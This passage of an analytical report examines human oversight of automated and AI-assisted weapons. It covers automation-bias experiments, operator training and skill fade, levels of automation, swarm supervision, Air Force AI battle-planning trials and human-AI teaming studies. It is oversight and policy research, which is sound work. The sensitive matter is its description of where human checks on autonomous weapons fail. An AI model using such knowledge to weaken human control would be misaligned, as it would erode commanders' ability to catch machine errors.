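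The record applies most directly to weapons that defend their own crews. The people in these cases believed they would die if they hesitated, which pushed them towards firing. An officer who sends a radar-hunting munition over enemy territory is under less of that pressure and may have an hour to call it off. But she would have to stay alert for that hour and would still need a source of information other than the munition's own sensor. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such source, and most of the sources on the *Gettysburg* had broken down.

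Much of the work that could have prevented the friendly-fire losses had to be done in the weeks before the engagement: loading the IFF codes, narrowing the computer's criteria to the missiles the enemy actually had, planning safe routes home and telling the watch which equipment was broken. This supports the view that limits and preparations made in advance are a real form of control, and probably a more dependable one than a last-minute veto. But they still depend on people, and in 2003 and 2024 the people responsible had not done the work.

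## Does training prevent over-reliance? The experiments

The US Army changed its Patriot training after the losses of 2003, and the CCW draft of December 2025 would have asked every state to train operators and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether such training works, mostly on students. Their results suggest that training can make people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from a machine, but that it is much harder to train them to notice what the machine has missed.

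### Three ways to go wrong with a machine's advice

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, and an *omission error* is missing something the machine did not report. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, is called *algorithm aversion* or under-reliance.

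An army that measures only overall accuracy can miss all of these errors. In an invented example, three operators each classify 100 aircraft and missiles with a computer's help. The computer gets 90 right, labels five friendly aircraft as hostile and fails to flag five missiles.

| Operator | Right when the computer is right (of 90) | Right when it flags a friendly aircraft (of 5) | Right when it misses a missile (of 5) | Total right |
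|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the computer | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Distrusts the computer | 80 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Checks alarms but nothing else | 86 | 4 | 0 | 90 |

All three operators score 90 per cent. The one who always follows the computer would fire on five friendly aircraft and let five missiles through. The distrustful operator avoids those ten mistakes but makes ten others by overruling correct advice. These two operators need different training, because telling both to trust the computer less would make the distrustful one worse.

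### Cadets and civilians

Few published experiments on automation bias have used military participants. The most recent, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets had basic military training but were not experienced operators.

Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, based on its wings and tail. In most rounds, the participant then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

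In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and a few other differences. The paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those when the advice was right.

The difference is large, but the experiment cannot establish that training caused it, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train one group of cadets and leave another untrained. The cadets were volunteers who took the test in 2025, while the public had taken it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone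 who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The statistical adjustment included practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability.

The cadets did not seem any better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is harder to interpret. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets would complete about 524 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the published total is 516, so that total probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be cases in which the cadet kept an answer that was already right.

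The experiment also did not test omission errors, because participants looked at every aircraft whether or not the machine had flagged it, whereas a supervisor watching a radar screen has to decide where to look.

### Can a little knowledge make things worse?

The public sample came from a larger experiment that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how a person's background in AI affects reliance on it. They recruited about 9,000 adults, none of them as soldiers. They combined quiz answers, experience with programming and AI applications, and general familiarity with AI into one index, then estimated how often people changed their answer after receiving AI advice.

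People with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. If they are right, a short introductory course could make a novice more reliant on a weapon's software, and only a longer course would reduce that reliance.

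The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The curve compares different people at one time, and nobody took a course. Very few people were at the expert end, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Some switches also corrected mistakes. Among participants with poor practice scores, the share of switches that did so rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased, which is a better reason to teach operators about AI than the curve is.

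In the West Point analysis, by contrast, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. It had a smaller sample and tested only whether following wrong advice rose or fell steadily with AI background, so it could have missed a curved relationship. General knowledge of AI may also matter less than knowledge of the particular system. An operator may understand how a neural network learns but not know that her weapon confuses weather radars with military ones.

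A more basic limitation of both experiments is that the advice was right in only about half the rounds, and participants received no feedback on their answers after the practice rounds. Operators of a real weapon would probably see it give good advice for months before it made a serious error, so they would have a much better reason to trust it.

### Training people about automation bias

The most direct test of training is more than twenty years old. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes two experiments in which students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

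In the first experiment, half of the 80 students had a computer aid that announced these events. It failed to announce six of the hundred events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screens. But they handled more of the routine events correctly and scored higher overall, at about 89 per cent compared with 84.

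A summary of this experiment can therefore favour either group. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick wrote in the abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), that participants without automation had outperformed those with it. That is true of the events the aid missed but, according to the NASA report, not of all one hundred events.

On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They failed to check the aid even though they underestimated it, so too much faith in it does not fully explain the failure. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, so some distrust may help, but convincing operators that a weapon is fallible does not by itself teach them to catch its mistakes.

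In the other experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs and gave them one of three kinds of instruction. One group was told that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and a second was told that they had to. The third was also told that they had to check, and was taught about commission and omission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

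The lesson about automation bias reduced commission errors by about a third. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check. The order to check did not significantly reduce errors by itself, and neither did the on-screen prompt or a second crew member.

None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same difference between the two kinds of error in the published version. A likely explanation is that a wrong instruction gives the operator a cue to check. When the machine misses an event, she has no such cue, so she has to keep searching the whole display while doing her other tasks, and she has no more time for this even if she was reminded to do it in a lecture.

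Training might therefore help a weapon's operator reject a false target that the machine proposes, but do little to help her notice an ambulance that is beside a real target and not marked by the machine. Alberdi et al. argue from examples in health care that training and new procedures do not address every cause of apparent over-reliance. An operator may miss the ambulance because she looked first at the things the software marked and ran out of time, even if she has no particular faith in the software.

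The researchers tested students in a laboratory immediately after the lesson, so the results do not show how long the improvement would last or whether it would hold under fear and fatigue. NASA also tested two-person pilot crews, which remained prone to automation bias, according to Skitka's report.

### A decision aid for redirecting missiles

While the US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, Mary Cummings, who later addressed the GGE, studied the choice of which missile to send against a new target. A controller might have to make that choice quickly, with as many as 128 missiles in a strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer's recommendation would help.

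The participants were 64 engineering undergraduates, not sailors. Each had about ninety minutes of training and passed a test on reading the display, a printed grid of missiles and targets. They chose a missile once with recommendations on the grid and once without. For half the participants, the recommendation was wrong because the briefing included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account.

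The students decided significantly faster with recommendations, and the effect was large. Recommendations made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but students who received a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those who received a right one. They had the information they needed to reject the wrong recommendation, and they had all passed the test, so basic competence with the display was not enough to prevent these mistakes.

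Cummings and Guerlain responded by redesigning the software. The next prototype would find every missile that could reach the target but would not recommend one. They cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming on aircraft in flight, in which pilots with an aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the state of the aircraft and leave the choice of action to the pilot. Such a design may be a more dependable safeguard than training, because it still works when the operator has forgotten what the course taught. But it makes decisions slower, and some air-defence crews do not have the extra time.

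### Other remedies

Armies could also make operators answer for their decisions. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues did this with airline pilots in a flight simulator, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation did behave differently. According to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a NASA abstract covering experiments with students and commercial pilots, such people checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both check more and feel more accountable, so making operators accountable may not have the same effect.

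People can become more likely to accept an AI's errors when disagreeing with it takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, a 2026 experiment, participants reviewed an AI's suggestions, and some had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. Those participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. An army that required a written reason to reject a target but only a click to approve one could create the same incentive. It could avoid this by requiring the same amount of work for both.

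Information about a system's reliability does affect how people use it. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person mattered much less. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. A confidence score on a weapon's display would help only if it was accurate where the crew was using the weapon. If the system was overconfident, a crew that paid attention to the score could perform worse.

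Explanations have similar risks, as Green warned about government software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people check the machine's output independently. For a targeting system, this could mean showing the original image next to the label so that the operator can check the label herself.

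Showing trainees the machine's failures is more promising, though the evidence for it is indirect. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore stay more alert if they regularly encounter errors in training. But a unit can't make its weapon less accurate in the field to keep operators alert, and the benefit of training may fade once they return to a system that is almost always right.

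Armies could also require operators to decide before they see the software's answer, which helped people in some of the studies Green cited. The aircraft experiments do not test this, because every participant decided first. Their results may therefore underestimate over-reliance on systems that display a recommendation from the start. Deciding first also takes time, and it cannot help with an object that the operator never looks at.

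Over-reliance can affect people's confidence as well as their decisions. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats, software that marked possible targets did not improve performance at times of day when participants were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. Testing a well-rested crew may therefore be a poor way to predict how it will perform at the end of a long watch.

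Some people also need encouragement to use the machine. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), 57 computer science students tended to disagree with recommendations about cyber threats when these came from an AI. Expertise in machine learning made no difference, but students with more expertise in security agreed with them more often. As in the West Point experiment, general knowledge of AI may have mattered less than skill at the task.

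### Skills fade, and software changes

The best protection against a wrong recommendation may be the ability to do the job without it. In a study summarised in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20 per cent right and very experienced ones 46 per cent.

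Experience therefore more than doubled the readers' chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the experts erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study also suggests that a new operator and an expert could look equally competent while the machine was right, so a commander would discover the difference only when the machine failed.

An operator can lose this kind of skill by using the machine, as Patriot crews did. Someone who classifies radar contacts by hand every day has to remember what a descending jet looks like. If the software classifies them for her, she gets less practice and may gradually stop looking at the details that would reveal an error. The loss is easy to overlook because the unit's results stay good until the software makes a mistake or an enemy jams it.

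The obvious remedy is for operators to practise regularly with the automation switched off. How often they need to do so depends on the task and the person, so an army would have to measure how quickly its operators' skills decline. It could test a group of them without the software at one, three and six months after their course, and schedule refresher training before the average score falls below the required standard. Practising with the software on would not serve the same purpose, because a good score could be due mostly to the software.

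Software updates can also make an operator's knowledge of the machine out of date, even if her skill is intact. Suppose the makers of the radar-hunting munition improve its signal library. The old version sometimes attacked weather radars, so operators learned to check the search area for them. The new version recognises weather radars but sometimes attacks the radars at small airports. It makes fewer errors overall, but it could hit more civilian radars if operators caught most of the old errors and don't know about the new ones.

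Operators need a new course when an update changes what the weapon mistakes for a target, but not when it only changes the colour of a menu. The Pentagon's directive already requires new tests after significant changes to a weapon. An army could use those tests to identify the new version's typical errors, and bar anyone from operating it until they had practised catching them. Ideally, operators would train before the army installed the update, because soldiers already in combat may have no time for a course.

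### What an inspector could test

A duty to provide "appropriate training" is easy to declare, but almost any training would satisfy it. An army can show that every operator attended a two-hour lecture, but the experiments give little reason to think attendance is enough to prevent over-reliance. An inspector would learn more from a test with planted errors, particularly if the three kinds of mistake were reported separately.

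| Training duty | What an inspector could test | What the army could only declare |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the system's limits | Whether operators can identify situations in which it tends to fail | That they will remember this in combat |
| Reduce commission errors | How many planted false recommendations they reject | That it has reduced bias "as much as possible" |
| Reduce omission errors | How many planted objects they find that the machine did not flag | That they stay vigilant on long, quiet watches |
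| Prevent under-reliance | How many correct recommendations they accept in the same test | That their trust is "appropriate" |
| Maintain skills | Their scores without the software, at set intervals | That everyday experience keeps them proficient |
| Retrain after updates | Training dates, and new scores with the current version | That an update was too minor to matter |
| Make operators accountable | Written orders and logs of decisions | That operators feel responsible |

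In their Georgetown report on Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues recommended qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. A cheap written examination could cover the top row of the table. But the students in the Tomahawk experiment had also passed a test, so practical results should count for more than the written examination.

A practical test also has to reflect how rarely the machine fails. The aid in Skitka's first experiment was wrong on about 12 of every 100 events, and operators who expect errors that often will probably look harder for them. If a real system errs once in 1,000 contacts, an inspector would need to watch 20,000 contacts to see an operator face 20 errors. It would be more practical to plant a few errors during ordinary training watches over several months, without telling the crew when.

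Even 20 errors are too few to judge one person precisely. An operator who catches 18 of them scores 90 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 68 to 99 per cent. Inspectors would get a more reliable result by combining a whole unit's scores, although a unit with a good average could still include a dangerous operator.

The planted errors would also be limited to those somebody had thought of. *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' March statement to the GGE, warned that realistic simulations indicate how simpler, predictable weapons will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones. The same problem affects training. Instructors who know that the munition confuses weather radars and airport radars can prepare a crew for that error, but not for one that no test has revealed.

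Foreign inspectors are unlikely to see these tests or their results. An enemy could learn from the results which decoys work best, and the drafts negotiated in Geneva gave no outside body the right to inspect. A national auditor with security clearance could run the tests, much as the Government Accountability Office already examines the Pentagon's AI projects. Governments could then publish the test method and whether each unit passed, while keeping the specific errors secret. Other states would still have to trust the auditor, but they would know that operators had been tested on what they do when the machine is wrong.

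## How should work be divided between people and machines? The teaming trials

An operator who misses planted errors in a test may need better training, or her army may have given her the wrong job. If the job is to watch a quiet radar screen for hours, designers can assign it to software and give the operator work she does better. American researchers and the US Air Force have tried several such arrangements since 2021. They measured speed, workload and the tactical quality of plans, but published no results on whether the plans were lawful.

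### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed ten levels for sharing a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

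A weapon with a person in the loop is at level 5, and one with a person on the loop is at level 6. The higher levels distinguish between weapons that are all called "out of the loop", such as those that report what they are about to hit and those that report nothing. Without a report, investigators may have only wreckage as evidence.

A single level of automation for a whole weapon can still mislead, because an engagement involves more than one decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which can have its own level of automation. For example, the radar-hunting munition could find and identify a radar automatically but need an officer's approval by radio before it dives.

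| Function | What happens in the engagement | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The munition scans the area for radar signals | High |
| Analysing it | Software compares a signal with its library and reports a match | High |
| Deciding | The munition proposes the target and the officer approves or refuses | Level 5 |
| Acting | The munition dives and steers itself to the source | High, unless the officer aborts |

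The army could truthfully say that a person decides, but she cannot repeat the analysis her approval depends on. A drone crew that found the same radar on video, identified it themselves and fired a homing missile would perform the first three functions largely by hand, while the last would be as automatic as before.

If engineers remove the munition's radio link, only the decision and the chance to abort change. Both versions use the same signal library, so a bad entry would produce the same wrong match in each. A rule that covered only the decision would not cover the function where that error occurs.

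Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation changes what people do and can require new kinds of coordination. Before the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, for example, the Patriot director had to keep track of which mode every battery was in.

The levels are more useful for describing a weapon than for predicting how well its crew will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, wrote that such models had shown "little utility in predicting performance outcomes". A treaty that required level 5 for every attack would therefore specify who authorizes each attack, but it would not establish that the arrangement was safe.

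### How many vehicles can one person handle?

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles that one operator can manage *fan-out*. The usual estimate, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out in slightly different notation, is:

Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then spend on it. If a vehicle can be left alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, it takes up 30 of every 150 seconds, or a fifth of the operator's time, so she can handle five vehicles.

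Suppose she must also make a legal assessment during each interaction, which raises IT to 90 seconds. The formula gives 2.3, so she can handle two vehicles. If her army still gives her five, attending to each one once takes 450 seconds, and each vehicle goes unattended for 360 seconds when only 120 is safe. She must then either leave the vehicles alone too long or shorten the legal assessments.

Neglect time also depends on the setting. The other figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary.

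| Setting | NT (seconds) | IT (seconds) | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 120 | 30 | 5 |
| The same, with legal review | 120 | 90 | 2 |
| Busy town, with legal review | 60 | 90 | 1 |
| Empty sea, with legal review | 600 | 90 | 7 |

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The vehicles are alike and work on independent tasks. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state both conditions for their own related model.
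- The vehicles need attention one after another. Munitions hunting radars may all find targets within the same minute, when an enemy switches on a whole air-defence network.
- Moving between vehicles costs no time. In practice the operator has to remember what each vehicle is doing, and Olsen and Goodrich note that the effort per vehicle rises as she takes on more.
- There is useful work for every extra vehicle, and the vehicles do not get in each other's way.
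- The operator knows how long she can leave each vehicle. If she does not trust it, she will check it sooner than necessary.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the last of these assumptions by separating the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage. The wider the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's ability, the further the actual number fell below the maximum. Five is therefore an upper limit, and managing that many keeps the operator busy every second, with no time to notice anything the vehicles have not reported.

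For weapons, a bigger difficulty is deciding what "acceptably" means. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measures such as speed towards a goal or the number of targets destroyed. The radar munition would still score well on those measures as it followed the enemy's truck into a village. An army concerned with the law would have to define neglect time as how long the officer's last judgement about the area remains valid, and that could be very short over a village.

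### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied a field exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an army base on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. It was the last exercise in an urban swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of small aerial drones and ground robots through a mock town.

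Two trained commanders worked in shifts. An algorithm estimated their workload from sensor readings of signs of physical and mental effort, and classified the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. Adams told the university that workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders completed their missions.

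The result is consistent with the fan-out estimate, because a commander was in effect supervising a few groups of vehicles, which is much easier than handling a hundred individually. Commanders chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software selected suitable vehicles and sent them. Planners had also prepared and rehearsed much of each mission in a simulator.

The organisers used printed tags, similar to QR codes, to represent hostile forces, non-combatants and explosives. The robots looked up each tag in a table, so they did not have to tell a fighter from a civilian. In a real town, that identification would be the hardest part of the commander's work. If ten of the hundred vehicles each found a possible target within fifteen minutes, and each target took 90 seconds to review, the reviews alone would fill the entire period.

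The study had only two commanders, both from the team that built the system, so it shows that the task is possible but not how an average soldier would do. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team in the DARPA programme instead divided the human work into five roles, including a commander who set objectives but did not command the swarm directly, an operator who turned the plan into tactics, and an engineer who monitored the vehicles' condition. This commander had more time to think about the mission but needed other people to carry out the orders.

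### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For each, it chose one part of a battle manager's work and invited software companies to build tools for it within about two weeks. In the first, in April, crews established a baseline by starting with only their existing tools and training, according to ExecutiveGov.

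The second trial, in July, was about choosing a weapon for a target that had already been identified. Six companies and one military team took part. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone and was about as accurate. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

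Reading all 6,000 solutions in that hour would leave 0.6 seconds for each. The news site DefenseScoop reported that the software ranked its recommendations. The operator would therefore not need to read them all, but would depend on the ranking. In one company's case, about 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. The Air Force said that a single fix would have raised the company's valid share to more than 90 per cent.

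Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that the algorithm produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he described software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He expected that a person would need to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

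In the third experiment, in September, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to devise whole courses of action, such as a long-range strike or a new base for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 per cent.

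These figures compare the best tool with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gave several other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, gave them about 20 pages of new material and put them under time pressure. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the winning tool reformatted the spreadsheets and rewrote the briefing so that its software could read them. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

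The September simulation also could not fully include weather, which Claude had given as an example of what the software missed in July. Organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand instead. The 97 per cent result may therefore partly reflect a test that did not fully cover a known weakness.

An unlawful plan could also have scored well. A plan to hit an ammunition truck beside a crowded market can specify the right weapon and allow enough fuel and time to reach the target. To find out whether software produces unlawful plans more or less often than people do, the organisers could put hospitals, markets and aid convoys into the scenario, then ask military lawyers to assess the plans without telling them which came from a machine.

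### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools in an experiment called MASH. The first recommended options for dealing with a target, the second ranked the available weapons and other capabilities, and the third added supporting forces and timing. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and, a week later, completed five or six in the same time with the software.

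Practice may explain part of the improvement, even if it was large, since his team had spent the week on such problems. The evidence for it is also one officer's account. When Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), the analysis was still under way, and he described only "initial trends" towards faster decisions and more options.

Connecting tools can also compound their errors. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right 73 per cent of the time. An operator who sees only the finished plan may not know which step went wrong. She would have a better chance of finding out if she could inspect the list of targets before the software chose weapons for them.

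Another DASH followed in July, judging by the date on a photograph in Henley's U.S. Air Force article, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario, which came closer to a legal test than anything reported from the earlier experiments. The article gives no figures for how many plans followed the new rules, and the published accounts of the other trials give no figures for compliance either.

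| Trial | What it assessed | Who or what judged the results | Result on legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA swarm, 2021 | Workload and completed missions | The developers' algorithm, and the commanders' own ratings | None reported |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Speed, number and quality of weapon choices | The Air Force and its research partners | None reported |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Speed, and whether plans were viable and tactically valid | The Air Force | None reported |
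| MASH, May 2026 | Speed, number and quality of options | Operators acting as expert evaluators, with research staff | None reported |
| DASH, July 2026 | Workload and how crews carried out each step | Air Force researchers and their software | None reported |

The operators in MASH gave feedback to developers sitting behind them, who then changed the tools. This works well for improving software, but it is a poor method of evaluation because the operators were judging tools they had helped to make. An independent team with new scenarios would give a more reliable result.

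### When people and AI do better together

The DASH 3 figures compare software with people but include no score for people using the software, which is how the Air Force intends to work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, were mostly outside the military and produced 370 separate results.

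Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse on average than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, a small effect). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

Results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks. People alone scored 55 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 and the two together scored 69. People scored 81 per cent at identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 and the two together scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

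The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better party at choosing between fixed options, which is what an operator does when she labels an aircraft hostile or friendly, or approves a course of action. They did somewhat better at creating things such as text or images, which resembles writing a course of action, though that gain was not statistically significant.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis with generative AI, using 420 papers that barely overlap with the first set. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination still did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. However, the same researchers ran both studies, and in the second, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked only 30 papers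 at each stage by hand.

Both studies complicate the case for having a person approve every target. If the software classifies aircraft better than its operator does, the operator's vetoes may make the results worse on average. But the experiments covered only tasks that researchers could score, and judging proportionality is not such a task. An average also counts a missed drone and a destroyed airliner as equal errors.

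The most useful finding for designers is that teams may do better when people and machines divide the work. In more than 95 per cent of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either people or machines alone, but with so few results this could have been chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results. Such experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled tests before anyone concludes that dividing the work caused the improvement.

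### Which tasks to reserve for people

A rule could apply the same idea by giving the operator a separate question to answer rather than have her repeat the machine's work. When the radar munition reports a match, she is unlikely to improve on its signal analysis, but she can look at a recent image and say what is beside the radar. She should answer before she sees the software's own estimate of the surroundings.

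The law gives reasons to reserve other work for people, however accurate machines are. Someone has to decide which kinds of object are lawful targets in the operation, weigh civilian deaths against the military advantage, and set or extend the area and duration of a search. Software can help by counting people in a street or estimating the effects of a blast, but weighing deaths against military advantage is a value judgement for a person to make.

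People also need to control which options the software considers. Ohlund compared its job to that of a staff officer who packages options for a general. If every option on the list strikes the truck beside the market, the general may not think of waiting for it to drive away. A simple safeguard would be to require planning software to include "wait" or "do not attack" on every list and to estimate what would be lost by the delay.

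No single division of work suits every setting, because the time available and the surroundings differ too much. The table gives a reasonable division for each of four settings.

| Setting | Machine's work | People's work beforehand | People's work during the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence at sea | Detect, classify and fire within set limits | Narrow the criteria, load identification codes and plan safe routes | Watch for faults and change the mode |
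| Radar munition over farmland | Search, match signals and dive | Choose the area and the search time | Check the target's surroundings, if there is a link |
| Swarm in a town | Navigate, avoid collisions and report finds | Assign streets and limit the use of force | Judge each person or building before any vehicle uses force |
| Strike planning | Match weapons, routes and fuel | Decide which targets to consider | Weigh civilian harm and the option of waiting |

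When a ship defends itself against missiles, a person has little to do, and requiring her to approve each shot could lead to the loss of the ship. Giving the machine the same role in a town would leave it to determine who is a fighter. A treaty that fixed a single level of automation would therefore be too strict for missile defence at sea or too loose for fighting in towns.

States could instead agree on a method. For each weapon and setting, an army would record who performs each of the four functions, test people and machines separately and together, and include lawful conduct in the score. It would also measure how long a proper review takes and use that to limit the number of weapons per operator. The test should include several weapons needing attention at once, because an average would hide the moments when the operator has to choose between a careful review and a quick one.

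A flexible division of work can also confuse crews. An officer may begin a watch by approving each target, then switch to automatic fire when a large attack arrives. Everyone involved has to know when the mode changes and when it changes back. Armies that allow such changes should show the current mode on every relevant screen, including those at headquarters, and make crews practise switching in both directions.
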